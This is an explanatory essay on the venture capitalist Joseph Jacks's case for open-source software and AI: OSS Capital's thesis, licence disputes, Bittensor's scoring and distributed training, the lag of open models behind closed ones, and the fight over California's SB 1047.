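# Joseph Jacks's advocacy of open-source AI

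## Jacks's career and his case for investing in open-source companies

Joseph Jacks is an American venture capitalist and the founder of OSS Capital, a fund that invests only in companies built on open-source software. Since 2018 he has argued that software developed in the open is gaining on software developed in secret. He has since extended the argument to artificial intelligence, where he favours openly released models and opposes safety regulation. His background is in selling and financing software, not in AI research, but he has invested in line with his views. *OSSC for an open future*, the fund's website, listed Stability AI, Liquid AI, Nous Research and Bittensor among its holdings in October 2024, which give him a financial interest in how the argument turns out. After Meta released its Llama 3.1 model as "open source" in 2024, the hosts of The Changelog, a long-running software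 podcast, invited him back to discuss it in *Open is the way*.

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, change, use and redistribute, under a licence that does not discriminate between users or uses. AI models do not fit this description neatly, because their behaviour depends mostly on their weights, the numbers learned in training, rather than on code that a person wrote. An open-weight model has weights that other people can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Someone who has only the weights can run and adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch, which is one reason people dispute whether such releases should be called "open source". Closed laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to their best models without releasing the weights.

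### From Talend to OSS Capital

Jacks came to open source through sales, as an early salesman at Talend, a French company whose software moves data between systems. In late 2022, on the podcast episode *Hacking Open Source Business Ep 3*, he recalled that Talend built products, hired people and dealt with its users quite differently from the proprietary company he worked for later. GOTC's 2021 conference biography, *Joseph Jacks*, lists TIBCO Software, Enstratius and Mesosphere among his other employers.

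In 2014 Jacks learned of Kubernetes, Google's open-source system for running applications across many machines, and started Kismatic, an early company selling Kubernetes tools and services to enterprises. Apprenda bought it in 2016. He also designed KubeCon, the conference for the Kubernetes community, and donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the Linux Foundation body to which Google had given Kubernetes. He says he contributed almost nothing to the Kubernetes project itself. A later startup, which tried to build an open-source programming language for distributed systems, failed.

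He then began blogging about how open-source companies differ from proprietary ones. The venture capitalists he knew saw open source as a cheap way to find customers. Jacks thought it also changed hiring, product development and pricing, and that a fund could specialise in it. OSS Capital started in September 2018. Its first fund, of about $50 million, made some 35 investments, and a second of similar size followed. Jacks credits his timing, because he was raising money in what he called the biggest bull market in history.

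### The investment thesis

In *OSS Capital's Vision for Open Source*, an interview with Rometsch (2021), Jacks defined a commercial open-source company, or COSS company, as one that would not exist without a particular open-source technology, whatever the company charges for. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, is a COSS company, but a bank that runs its servers on Linux is not. By his figures, COSS companies were worth a total of $10 billion in 2010, with Red Hat making up nine-tenths of that, and about $220 billion by 2021.

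The fund's slogan is that open source is eating software faster than software is eating the world, a play on a line by the investor Marc Andreessen. Jacks explains that software in general captures far more value, perhaps $10 trillion, but its growth is slowing, while the value captured by open-source companies is growing faster. The slogan compares rates of growth, so it could hold for many years while the value captured by open-source companies remains comparatively small. Jacks told Rometsch that he was "not a maximalist" and expected closed companies to be around for another century.

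Open code should spread faster than closed code, partly because it costs almost nothing to distribute. A developer can download the program and try it without signing a contract, whereas a closed startup has to negotiate with each early customer. Jacks made this point to The Changelog in October 2018. The other reason is that users can alter open code. The founder of Cal.com, an appointment-booking company in the fund's portfolio, was running a recruiting business and wanted to customise the booking tool Calendly. He couldn't because it was proprietary, so he wrote an open alternative. More than a hundred people had contributed to it by late 2022. The introduction to Software Engineering Daily's *OSS Capital with Joseph Jacks* describes this process as a network effect, in which a popular project attracts thousands of developers who test and improve it.

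These mechanisms work on people who write software. Jacks concedes that most people neither know nor care whether an app is open, and that it would be hard to persuade a boardroom today to open up a company like Uber. To extend his argument from databases to everything else, he relies on a 2021 forecast that the world's roughly 30 million programmers would become about a billion within ten years. If that does not happen, the argument for infrastructure may still hold, but the general argument loses its main support.

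Jacks estimated, on what he admitted was anecdotal evidence, that between a fraction of 1% and at most 3 or 4% of an open-source project's users ever pay. He does not regard this as a defect, because a project can have so many users. If 500,000 organisations use a project and 1% of them each pay $20,000 a year, the company takes in $100 million a year, which was the threshold for an index of large COSS businesses that Jacks kept. He even says that source code has no value. He thinks customers pay for convenience and a good product, and would keep paying if the code were public.

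The usual way to collect that money is open core. The company keeps the central software open source and sells added features, typically ones that a large employer needs and a lone developer does not, such as security and compliance controls. GitLab, for example, sells different tiers to different kinds of buyer within the same organisation. Jacks listed three other models in 2018. A company can sell support and hold back no code, as Red Hat does, sell hardware with the software on it, or run a decentralised network that pays contributors as customers use the service. Bittensor is a network of this last kind. The obvious weakness of open core is that the company gains by keeping attractive features out of the free version. Chef, which makes tools for managing servers, gave the model up in 2019 and opened all its code. A post included in the notes to co-founder Adam Jacob's interview on The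 Changelog welcomed the change as a better match for the company's values.

Openness has drawbacks for the business too. The one Jacks hears about most from founders is a lack of usage data. A closed online service records every click, while an open-source company often cannot tell who is running its program, let alone how. Growth has also been expensive. By OSS Capital's own figures, the largest COSS companies of the past decade raised an average of more than $300 million each to reach $100 million in annual revenue. The fund hopes to show that 30 to 50% of that capital is enough.

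### The quarrel over licences

A company that gives away its core software risks having someone else sell it. Amazon can offer an open-source database as a paid cloud service and owe the original developers nothing. Several companies have responded by moving their software to "source-available" licences, which let outsiders read the code but not use it to compete. Redis did this with some of its software in 2018, and MongoDB and Elastic also changed their licences.

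Jacks thinks this is a mistake. OSS Capital urges its companies to keep their core technology under a permissive open-source licence permanently, and he believes no other venture fund asks for this. It is only a recommendation; "we don't have control over this", he said in 2022. One reason for the recommendation is that his investment thesis depends on a fixed meaning of "open source". If the term also covered code that competitors are not allowed to sell, the claim that open source is growing faster than other software would mean very little.

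Jacks also argues that internet and software companies have built more than $10 trillion of value largely on open-source code, and nobody accuses them of plundering it. The cloud providers have captured perhaps a tenth as much, and they bring the software to millions of customers. These totals are rough, and the comparison overlooks founders' worry about losing customers. A company that uses a database inside its own product does not take the database maker's customers, but a cloud provider that rents out the same database might. Jacks answers that the original company should out-innovate the copyist. That is good advice, but a small company facing Amazon's sales force may not be able to follow it.

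His own firm has ties to both sides of this issue. Heather Meeker, a licensing lawyer and founding partner of OSS Capital, drafted the Commons Clause that Redis adopted, and Jacks describes her as the main legal contributor to many source-available licences. He called the clause a stepping stone towards standard contracts for the industry.

In a late 2022 interview, Jacks said that fewer than 8% of the roughly 500 COSS companies in his database used a source-available licence for their core technology. He called it an open question how many would switch after gaining a large following, and guessed that such licences would mostly help closed companies open up. The following August, HashiCorp, whose account of its sales method he had praised in the interview, moved Terraform and other products to the Business Source License. Opponents organised OpenTF to keep Terraform open, and its founders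 appeared on a podcast from the computer maker Oxide. Mitchell (2023), in *HashiCorp’s New Licensing*, was more sympathetic. He noted that the company had been candid about defending itself against competitors, that the change left most users unaffected, and that investors who had put in more than $300 million expected paying customers. After IBM agreed to buy HashiCorp for $6.4 billion, Geerling's *Corporate Open Source is Dead* treated the deal as the end of an era. Redis abandoned its open licence in 2024 but added an open-source option, the AGPL, in May 2025. The analysts on RedMonk's *MonkCast with the Monks* (2025) discussed that licence's revival.

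### Do open-source companies pay better?

The most ambitious test of the financial claim comes from Boysel, Lavergne and Trifiro (2025), in *The State of Commercial Open Source 2025*. They followed more than 800 venture-backed COSS companies from first venture round to exit, using data from 2000 to 2024, and compared them with closed-source companies of similar age, location and sector. The headline results are very large:

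| Median valuation | Open-source companies | Closed-source companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At flotation | $1.3 billion | $171 million | about 7 |
| At acquisition | $482 million | $34 million | about 14 |

The Linux Foundation published the study with the Commercial Open Source Startup Alliance and Serena, a European venture fund that invests in open-source startups and supplied the financial research. All three stand to gain from favorable findings, so the method deserves a close look.

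The exit comparison covers only American infrastructure companies founded after 2018. Yet the paper also gives eight years as the typical time for a COSS company to go public, against 5.6 for software companies generally. A company founded in 2019 was at most about six years old when the data ended. Either the eight-year figure rests on a few unusually quick companies, or the note on method misdescribes the sample. A Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the valuations together and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain, found overwhelming evidence of a gap. But the test does not correct for a lopsided sample.

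The comparison could be lopsided in several ways. Only 12% of the COSS companies had reached an exit, and the medians leave out the rest. Some acquisition prices are undisclosed, and buyers have less reason to announce a small one. If five companies sell for $5 million, $10 million, $34 million, $200 million and $480 million, the median is $34 million, but it rises to $200 million if the two lowest prices stay private. Missing low prices would distort the ratio if they were more common among open-source companies. The ratio would also be distorted if researchers found famous open-source companies more easily than obscure ones. Jacks himself warned founders in 2021 about survivor bias, in which they copy a method because it worked for a dozen well-known companies.

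Boysel and colleagues also define COSS broadly, including companies with open AI weights and products that are partly proprietary. Databricks and xAI alone account for more than three-quarters of the $26.4 billion they count as COSS fundraising in 2024. HashiCorp is listed among that year's big open-source acquisitions, although it had already dropped its open-source licence. The figures therefore cannot show whether a company does better by staying open, which is the part of Jacks's thesis that sets him apart from other investors.

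A high exit price also doesn't necessarily mean a high return, because investors in COSS companies paid more to get in. At Series A, the first large venture round, COSS valuations were 1.6 times those of closed-source peers. The early-stage results are more persuasive. Among companies that raised seed money between 2015 and 2017, the open-source ones were 91% more likely to go on to a Series A. That comparison starts before anyone knows which companies will succeed, and it covers the stage at which OSS Capital invests. But popularity may explain some of the difference. Jacks looks for projects whose number of outside contributors is growing by 20 or 30% a month, and such projects might have prospered under another licence.

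### Profit or philanthropy

Jacks also argues that capitalism sustains open source better than philanthropy does. Most of the maintainers he approaches have never thought of starting a company. He tells them that a business will support their project more systematically than donations can, and may make them rich.

Boysel and colleagues offer some support. After funding rounds, the number of distinct contributors to a company's projects rose by 27% and the frequency of releases by 52%. But they compared the projects only with their own past, and investors seek out projects that are already growing. They had no historical download counts, so they estimated the reported sevenfold rise in downloads from the number of other projects that depend on the code. They did not compare venture funding with donations.

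Jacob Kaplan-Moss, a longtime developer of the web framework Django, wrote in 2024 that sustainability would require about a dozen people working full-time on Django at close to the industry's median pay, several dozen on the Python language, and a comfortable living for the lone maintainers of obscure but critical components. He wrote that nothing close to this exists. Venture capital is unlikely to provide this funding. Jacks himself looks for projects that store important data or carry it across a network, and considers a library that does neither very unlikely to support a large business. Much of the code that other software depends on is in such libraries, and their maintainers will still need donations, public money or an employer willing to pay for the work.

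## Can open AI overtake the closed laboratories?

Jacks wants "open source" to keep a fixed meaning, which is difficult once the product is an AI model. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Joseph Jacks*, he argued in a discussion of Llama 3.1 on The Changelog in July 2024 that weights are a different artefact from source code and that software terms fit such releases badly. A programmer can find and change the line of code responsible for some behaviour, but learns very little from reading billions of weights. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that open-weight releases exploit the good reputation of open source but offer few of its advantages.

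The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer may withhold data that it cannot legally share, which some free-software advocates opposed.

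Llama 3.1 does not meet this definition, because Meta released the weights without a detailed account of the data. Its licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and prohibits certain uses. The older software definition rules out discrimination between users or uses, so Llama 3.1 would not be open source even if weights counted as source code. The claim that open AI is catching up is therefore mostly about open-weight models.

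### The forecast

Jacks's own forecast is narrower and concerns Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own token, TAO, for AI work that other participants score. In May 2025 he told Khatri (2025), in *Why Bittensor (TAO) is drawing in crypto investors*, that what several well-funded rivals had produced "doesn't even scratch the surface of what Bittensor has produced". He went further that summer on The TAO Pod, a podcast he hosts with the writer and investor James Altucher. According to the notes for *Will Bittensor be Bigger than Bitcoin?* (Altucher and Jacks, 2025), the network could potentially build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, faster than centralised efforts. One segment compares Bittensor favourably with Elon Musk's xAI. By September 2025 the notes for *The TAO Pod* (Altucher and Jacks) described Bittensor's 100,000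 or more token holders as a federation that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could not beat.

These summaries give no year or benchmark for the forecast, so it is hard to say what would refute it. Similar predictions predate the podcast. In a leaked 2023 memo, recounted in the Linux Foundation's *We Have No Moat*, a Google employee warned that neither Google nor OpenAI was in a position to win and that open source was "lapping" them. A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted that open models would fall further behind because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* replied that the gap seemed to be closing, and cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were about a year behind. Open models have not overtaken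 the closed ones so far, though they remain fairly close.

### What carries over from software

Jacks argues that open-source AI can overtake the closed laboratories because many people can contribute to an open project, costs are falling, and pooled computing can substitute for one company's data centres.

Contributions to software such as Cal.com add up because developers can work on separate parts of a program and merge the results. A model's general abilities come mainly from a long training run that adjusts all its weights together. If one volunteer trains a copy of Llama on legal documents and another trains a copy on chemistry, combining the two into one model that is good at both is much harder than merging code. Outside contributors have done best at tasks such as making a model run on cheaper hardware or adapting it to a particular use. Developers quickly made many offshoots of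 the first Llama models, but all of them started from weights that Meta had paid to train.

Jacks's podcast cites DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose open-weight models shook the stock market in January 2025, as evidence of falling costs. According to the podcast's notes, its model cost $100 million, against billions at Western laboratories. DeepSeek is good evidence that a developer can achieve a lot with a smaller budget, but poor evidence for pooled computing, because it is a single company, backed by a hedge fund, that trains its models on its own cluster. Cheaper training also helps the largest spenders. If a new method halves the cost of reaching a given standard, an open developer saves money, but a closed laboratory with ten times the budget can use the same method to train a better model.

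Capital matters less in software than in AI, because a dissatisfied community can copy a software project and continue it. When HashiCorp changed Terraform's licence, opponents of the change already had the code and mainly needed programmers' time. If an AI developer stops releasing weights, users can keep and adapt the last model, but training a successor is expensive. Fortune (2025) noted in a report on Bittensor's backers that only large, centralised companies have the money to compete in training major models. Pooled computing is meant to solve this problem, and much of Jacks's forecast depends on whether it works.

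### The bet on Bittensor

In January 2024 Jacks announced that OSS Capital would commit $25 million to Bittensor, about half the size of the firm's first fund. Buteau lists grants, startups and long-term holdings among the commitment's purposes, with a horizon of more than ten years. Jacks also recruited Sami Kassab, a crypto researcher, as a partner. In Unchained's *Could Bittensor End Up Being the Only Crypto/AI Project That Matters?*, the two explained why they had "gone all-in". Another of Jacks's companies, Latent Holdings, builds tools for Bittensor.

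Jacks told Khatri that Bittensor had raised "zero dollars from venture capital", but venture investors have bought a lot of TAO. Khatri reports that about a year earlier the crypto funds Polychain and dao5 held more than $200 million and $50 million of it respectively, and the investment company Digital Currency Group held more than $100 million. Anyone who holds TAO gains when other people start to believe the forecast, whether or not the network ever trains a leading model, so the token's price is a bad guide to technical progress. It peaked at $757 in March 2024 and had fallen to roughly $360 by September 2025, while the network was growing.

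OSS Capital also owns part of Nous Research, best known for Hermes, a family of models it made by further training other developers' open-weight models. Nous once worked on Bittensor but left, and has since developed Psyche, a separate system for training models over the internet. The fund therefore has money in two competing designs. Its other AI holdings fit less well with its advice to keep core technology under a permissive licence. Stability AI, which makes image generators, and Liquid AI, which makes small, efficient models, have both released weights under licences that are free only for users below a certain annual revenue. Those releases are not open source by the standard Jacks applies to software.

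### How scores become payments

Bittensor consists of subnets, each of which sets its own task, such as answering users' requests with an existing model or training a new one. Participants called miners do the work, and validators score it. Fortune (2025) compares the miners to Bitcoin's, except that they compete to process AI computations. A validator's influence depends on its stake, which is the amount of the network's tokens it has locked up or others have entrusted to it.

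A validator could give a high score to a miner that it secretly owns. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes a defence against this. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake matched or exceeded. It lowers any score above this level to the level itself, then adds up the scores, weighted by stake. The miner's total is R = Σ S × min(W, C), where S is a validator's share of the stake, W is the score it gave and C is the consensus score.

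Suppose three validators score one miner:

| Validator | Share of stake | Score given | Score after the cut | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.120 |
| B | 35% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.070 |
| C | 25% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.265 |

Only C, with a quarter of the stake, supports a score of 0.90. A and C both support at least 0.30 and together have 65% of the stake, so 0.30 becomes the consensus. Without the cut, the miner's total would be 0.415.

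The payment also depends on the other miners' totals. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners, so if there is only one other miner, it gets 0.70 from A, 0.80 from B and 0.10 from C. The rule cuts B's 0.80 to 0.70, and the second miner's total comes to 0.55. The first miner then earns 0.265 out of 0.815, or 32.5% of the miners' reward, instead of the 41.5% it would have earned without the cuts. Miners together receive 41% of the tokens the network issues to a subnet, and validators receive another 41%. C also loses some of its reward for scoring above the consensus.

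The defence works only if honest validators hold most of the stake. If A joined C and also gave the first miner 0.90, the consensus would rise to 0.90 and the miner's total to 0.655. Cheating is also easier to hide when honest validators disagree. In simulations for Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, honest participants with 60% of the stake could keep that share by supplying 60% of the useful work if validators' scores did not vary at random, but had to supply 73% if the scores varied by 40% of their average. The rule also rewards agreement, so a subnet whose validators all run the same bad test will pay miners to do well on that test.

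The network has been more successful at running models than at training them. Scattered computers can easily share the work of running a model because requests from different users are independent of one another. Jacks's favourite example is Chutes, a subnet that rents out computing for existing models and had processed nearly 2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, by May 2025. He guessed that as a startup it "would probably be worth $10 billion, maybe $15 billion". The podcast notes also advertise Nvidia H200 chips on another subnet, Targon, at $1.20 to $1.30 an hour. That is roughly half the $2.50 to $3 or more that the notes list for competitors, although the notes call it a twentieth to a thirtieth. Subsidies in newly issued TAO may be paying for part of the saving. Tekin Salimi of dao5 told Khatri that some subnets must become profitable enough to survive without them.

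### The largest training run

Training is harder to spread out because the computers must all keep the same set of weights. In a data centre, they exchange updates after every step over very fast connections. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet, using Bittensor. They describe the run as the largest collaborative one of its kind to that date.

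Each participant copied the current model and trained it alone for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes. It then calculated how far its weights had moved and sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, each rounded to two bits. It kept a running tally of what it left out, so that small changes could build up and be sent later. Selecting and rounding the changes made the messages more than 146 times smaller. Sharing and combining them took about 70 seconds a round, so the chips spent roughly 94.5% of the time computing.

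Anyone with suitable equipment could join, so the run needed protection against useless or dishonest updates. A validator tested a sample of updates by checking whether each reduced the model's error on a small batch of text. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. A participant whose update helped more with the other text had probably copied someone else's work, and received a negative score. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run.

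On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, against Llama's 84.3%. The comparison is fair to the method, though Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the data and training recipes differed. Their model also did far better than Consilience, from Nous's Psyche network. Consilience's first run scored 24.2% on MMLU, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing.

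But Llama 2 dates from July 2023. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Much of this is due to the difference in scale. Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, while the largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion weights and trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so the Llama model used nearly 80 times as much.

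The run also makes Jacks's hardware claim look optimistic. According to the notes to the August 2025 episode, Bittensor has some 20,000 to 100,000 chips, enough to rival xAI "at zero CapEx", meaning without the network having to buy them. Covenant-72B used about 20 machines with eight advanced chips each, or roughly 160 chips at a time, which somebody still had to buy or rent. In Altucher's *The Next OpenAI is Tokenized*, the co-host imagines a child in India lending the network an old gaming card, but every participant in this run was expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. Lidin and colleagues did show that strangers can train a respectable model together. For the forecast to come true, the method must also work with thousands of times more computing power, and owners of that hardware must prefer TAO to what a closed laboratory would pay them.

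In April 2026 Covenant AI, the team responsible, left Bittensor and accused the network of "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). It alleged that Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, still held authority over the network and had suspended its token payments. Steeves denied having the power to suspend them, The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reported. A website that published whistleblowers' documents claimed that 38 of 41 network upgrades had come from infrastructure under Steeves's control, according to Unchained. Two months earlier, Jacks's podcast had presented Steeves's decision to step down from the OpenTensor Foundation, which develops the network, as a move towards decentralised governance. The allegations remain disputed, but Covenant AI's exit shows that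 a network dependent on a few skilled teams can suddenly lose its best one.

### How far behind are open models?

Open-weight models from ordinary companies are much closer to the frontier. The usual way to measure their lag is to find when a closed model first matched the best open-weight score on a benchmark. If the best open model scores 60 in December and a closed model first scored 60 in September, the lag is three months. Jamie Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolates the trend in this lag to the date when it would reach zero.

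That same day, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models. Raschka calculated this from benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag also varies by skill. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found that the gap in cybersecurity was roughly twice Raschka's figure for general ability.

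A lag of three months is very short for the software industry, and Aschenbrenner's prediction of a widening gap looks wrong for public models. Open models have at times matched closed ones on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, Tunguz (2026) counts several such moments, from DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3 in July 2026. Closed developers moved ahead again each time, and Tunguz concludes that open models have not materially led.

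These measurements also leave out closed laboratories' unreleased models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. If a laboratory's best internal model is four months ahead of its best public one, an open model three months behind the public one is seven months behind the internal one. Open developers may have unreleased models too, which would reduce the extra gap, but those models would have to be equally far ahead of their public ones to remove it. Closed laboratories can also use their internal models to speed up their research, which may help them stay ahead.

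Even if open models trailed closed ones by only a few weeks, that would not show that open developers are about to take the lead. Followers know which results are possible, can read what the leader publishes and can train on text from the leader's models, but none of this would help them once they were in front. Overtaking would mean that an open model did something no closed model could yet do, and that closed developers then took months to match it.

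The developers closest to overtaking the closed laboratories are companies, not decentralised networks. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, is venture-funded, and Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres. Both can stop releasing weights at any time. David Siegel, a co-founder of the hedge fund Two Sigma and an advocate of open source, conceded in Fortune (2026) that the most advanced systems are completely closed and that the trend is accelerating.

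Jacks's business thesis does not require open models to overtake closed ones. A company that wants to sort customer emails has little reason to pay extra for the last three months of progress, and may value being able to run and adapt the model itself. Open-weight models could win a large share of such work without leading. Having the most advanced model matters far more to a laboratory that is using AI to build its next model, or to a government worried about cyberattacks.

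## His opposition to AI safety regulation and the replies to it

Jacks's clearest public act against AI regulation was to sign an *Open Letter* in September 2024 asking Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, to veto Senate Bill 1047, which would have put safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. He was number 206 of 228 signatories. They argued that the bill would stifle open-source AI, discourage investment and hurt small businesses, though they also called themselves "all for thoughtful regulation" grounded in evidence. Dozens of them attached messages to the governor, but Jacks did not. His signature shows that he opposed this bill, but not that he would oppose every safety law.

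Two leaders of Nous Research, an OSS Capital holding, also signed and gave their reasons. Jeffrey Quesnelle wrote that the company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. Shivani Mitra called it "an attempt at regulatory capture by powerful monopolies". Legislators had rewritten much of the bill by then, so one has to judge both complaints against the final text.

### The bill and its amendments

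In its final form, SB 1047 covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that gives 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. So the bill would not have applied to the Llama models Meta released in July 2024, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out that month. Training Covenant-72B, the model later trained on Bittensor, took about a two-hundredth of the threshold number of operations.

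Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially help to cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

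The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could be fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation, and could also owe damages.

Many of the best-known objections concerned an earlier text. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, by a blogger who supported the bill, went through them and accepted that several were reasonable. The amendments dealt with most of these:

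| | Early text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance on unspecified benchmarks | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| False certification | Perjury, a crime | Perjury clause removed |
| Fine-tuned copies | No clear point at which an outsider's extra training ended the original developer's responsibility | The outsider takes over after 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million |

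The $100 million test also addressed the worry that a university or a small startup might one day be able to afford 10^26 operations. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but models costing less than $100 million would have stayed exempt.

Opponents often claimed that the bill would end open releases, because a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. They were wrong about the shutdown duty, which even the early text limited to copies in the developer's possession. That text was worded loosely enough that the magazine Asterisk asked the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, to confirm its meaning. By August 2024 "full shutdown" covered only derivatives "controlled by a developer", as an X user pointed out in a Birdwatch (2024) note correcting someone else's post. Meta would not have had to switch off a copy that a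 stranger had downloaded.

Their objection to liability for other people's actions still applied after the bill was amended. The original developer's duty of care covered any copy that an outsider fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold is close to the computing used for the whole of Llama 3.1, so almost all fine-tuning would have fallen below it. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, an essay in From the New World, quotes Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who objected that the bill was still "applying liability to downstream use". The essay's warning of fines large enough to bankrupt any individual or small company is less convincing, because only a developer that had spent more than $100 million on training, or $10 million on fine-tuning, could incur them.

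Lofgren's point is harder to answer. Suppose Meta had released a covered model trained to refuse questions about weapons, and a group had cheaply removed the refusals and used the model in an attack. Meta would not have been automatically liable, but a court would have asked whether it took reasonable care, and Meta would have known in advance that people could remove the refusals. A developer could have released a model that could not give dangerous help, but probably not one whose only protection was its refusal training. Astral Codex Ten conceded that the law would eventually stop some open releases for this reason, and thought that sounded good.

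The bill could thus have hurt companies it did not cover. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia, told Newsom that the open-source community relies on models released by big organisations, and that those organisations would now find release far too risky. Nous's own work was far below the bill's thresholds, but it fine-tunes other developers' models, so it had reason to care what Meta would do. In June 2024, *What policy makers need to know about AI* noted that the two other leading open models, both generally stronger than Llama 3, came from China. If California had made Meta more cautious, users might have switched to the Chinese models.

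Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Kevin Frazier, discussing the veto on a Lawfare podcast, found it ironic that some critics thought the bill did too little and others too much. Newsom drew on both complaints in his veto message, objecting that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. Although this was mostly an argument for a different law, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter to readers of an AI newsletter, celebrated the veto as a win for open source. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, instead mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

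### Who gains from regulation?

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its largest companies. Neil Chilson, then head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, explained in his message to Newsom how SB 1047 might have done this. Courts would have had to decide what counts as reasonable care, and the safest course for a developer would have been to copy everyone else. A startup with a new and perhaps better safety method would have taken a larger legal risk than one that imitated OpenAI. The policy analyst Dean Ball worries more broadly, as Robert Wiblin summarised when interviewing him, that premature rules may work through bodies that AI companies have captured and make open-source alternatives harder to build.

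The usual reply is that the companies supposed to benefit from the bill did not want it. A second Birdwatch (2024) note corrected a post by pointing out that Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed the bill. Anthropic had asked for amendments, and Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI #78*, a weekly newsletter sympathetic to the bill, that the company got most of what it wanted. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA was one of the bill's major endorsers, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the union's first concern was AI copying its members' voices.

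This makes it unlikely that the large laboratories designed SB 1047 for their own benefit, but it does not refute Chilson's argument, because a company can dislike a rule and still gain from it if its rivals suffer more. The bill's thresholds are a better reply to him. A company that can spend $100 million on one training run can afford lawyers and testers, and Astral Codex Ten guessed that testing would add less than 1% to the cost of such a run. The main risk to small companies was that Meta would stop releasing the models they depended on, which it was already free to do at any time.

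Jacks's own recorded complaint about large AI companies concerns control. In the notes to their podcast episode of 12 August 2025, Jacks and his co-host Altucher list the "centralization risks" of leaving AI to Elon Musk and Meta, and offer Bittensor as the solution. They also recommend user-owned AI agents as a way to avoid Big Tech's biases. After another episode with Jacks, Altucher complained in *If This AI Fails, So Does Humanity* that five companies and perhaps three governments decide what AI learns and who may use it. Those words are Altucher's, but he describes the episode as a joint argument for "permissionless" AI, which people can build without anyone's approval.

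The notes single out Meta, even though at the time it had given away more capable models than almost any other American company. Downloadable weights evidently don't satisfy the complaint on their own, since Meta still decided what to train and release. The complaint does not depend on the capture argument, because it would stand even if no government regulated AI.

### Extinction risk and effective accelerationism

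Jacks discusses whether AI endangers humanity, and Bittensor's role in reducing the danger, in the last listed segment of his interview with Unchained, but the published notes do not include his conclusion. Bittensor could reduce the danger of one company controlling AI. It is less obvious how it would prevent a dangerous model, because the network pays miners for safe behaviour only on subnets whose validators test for it.

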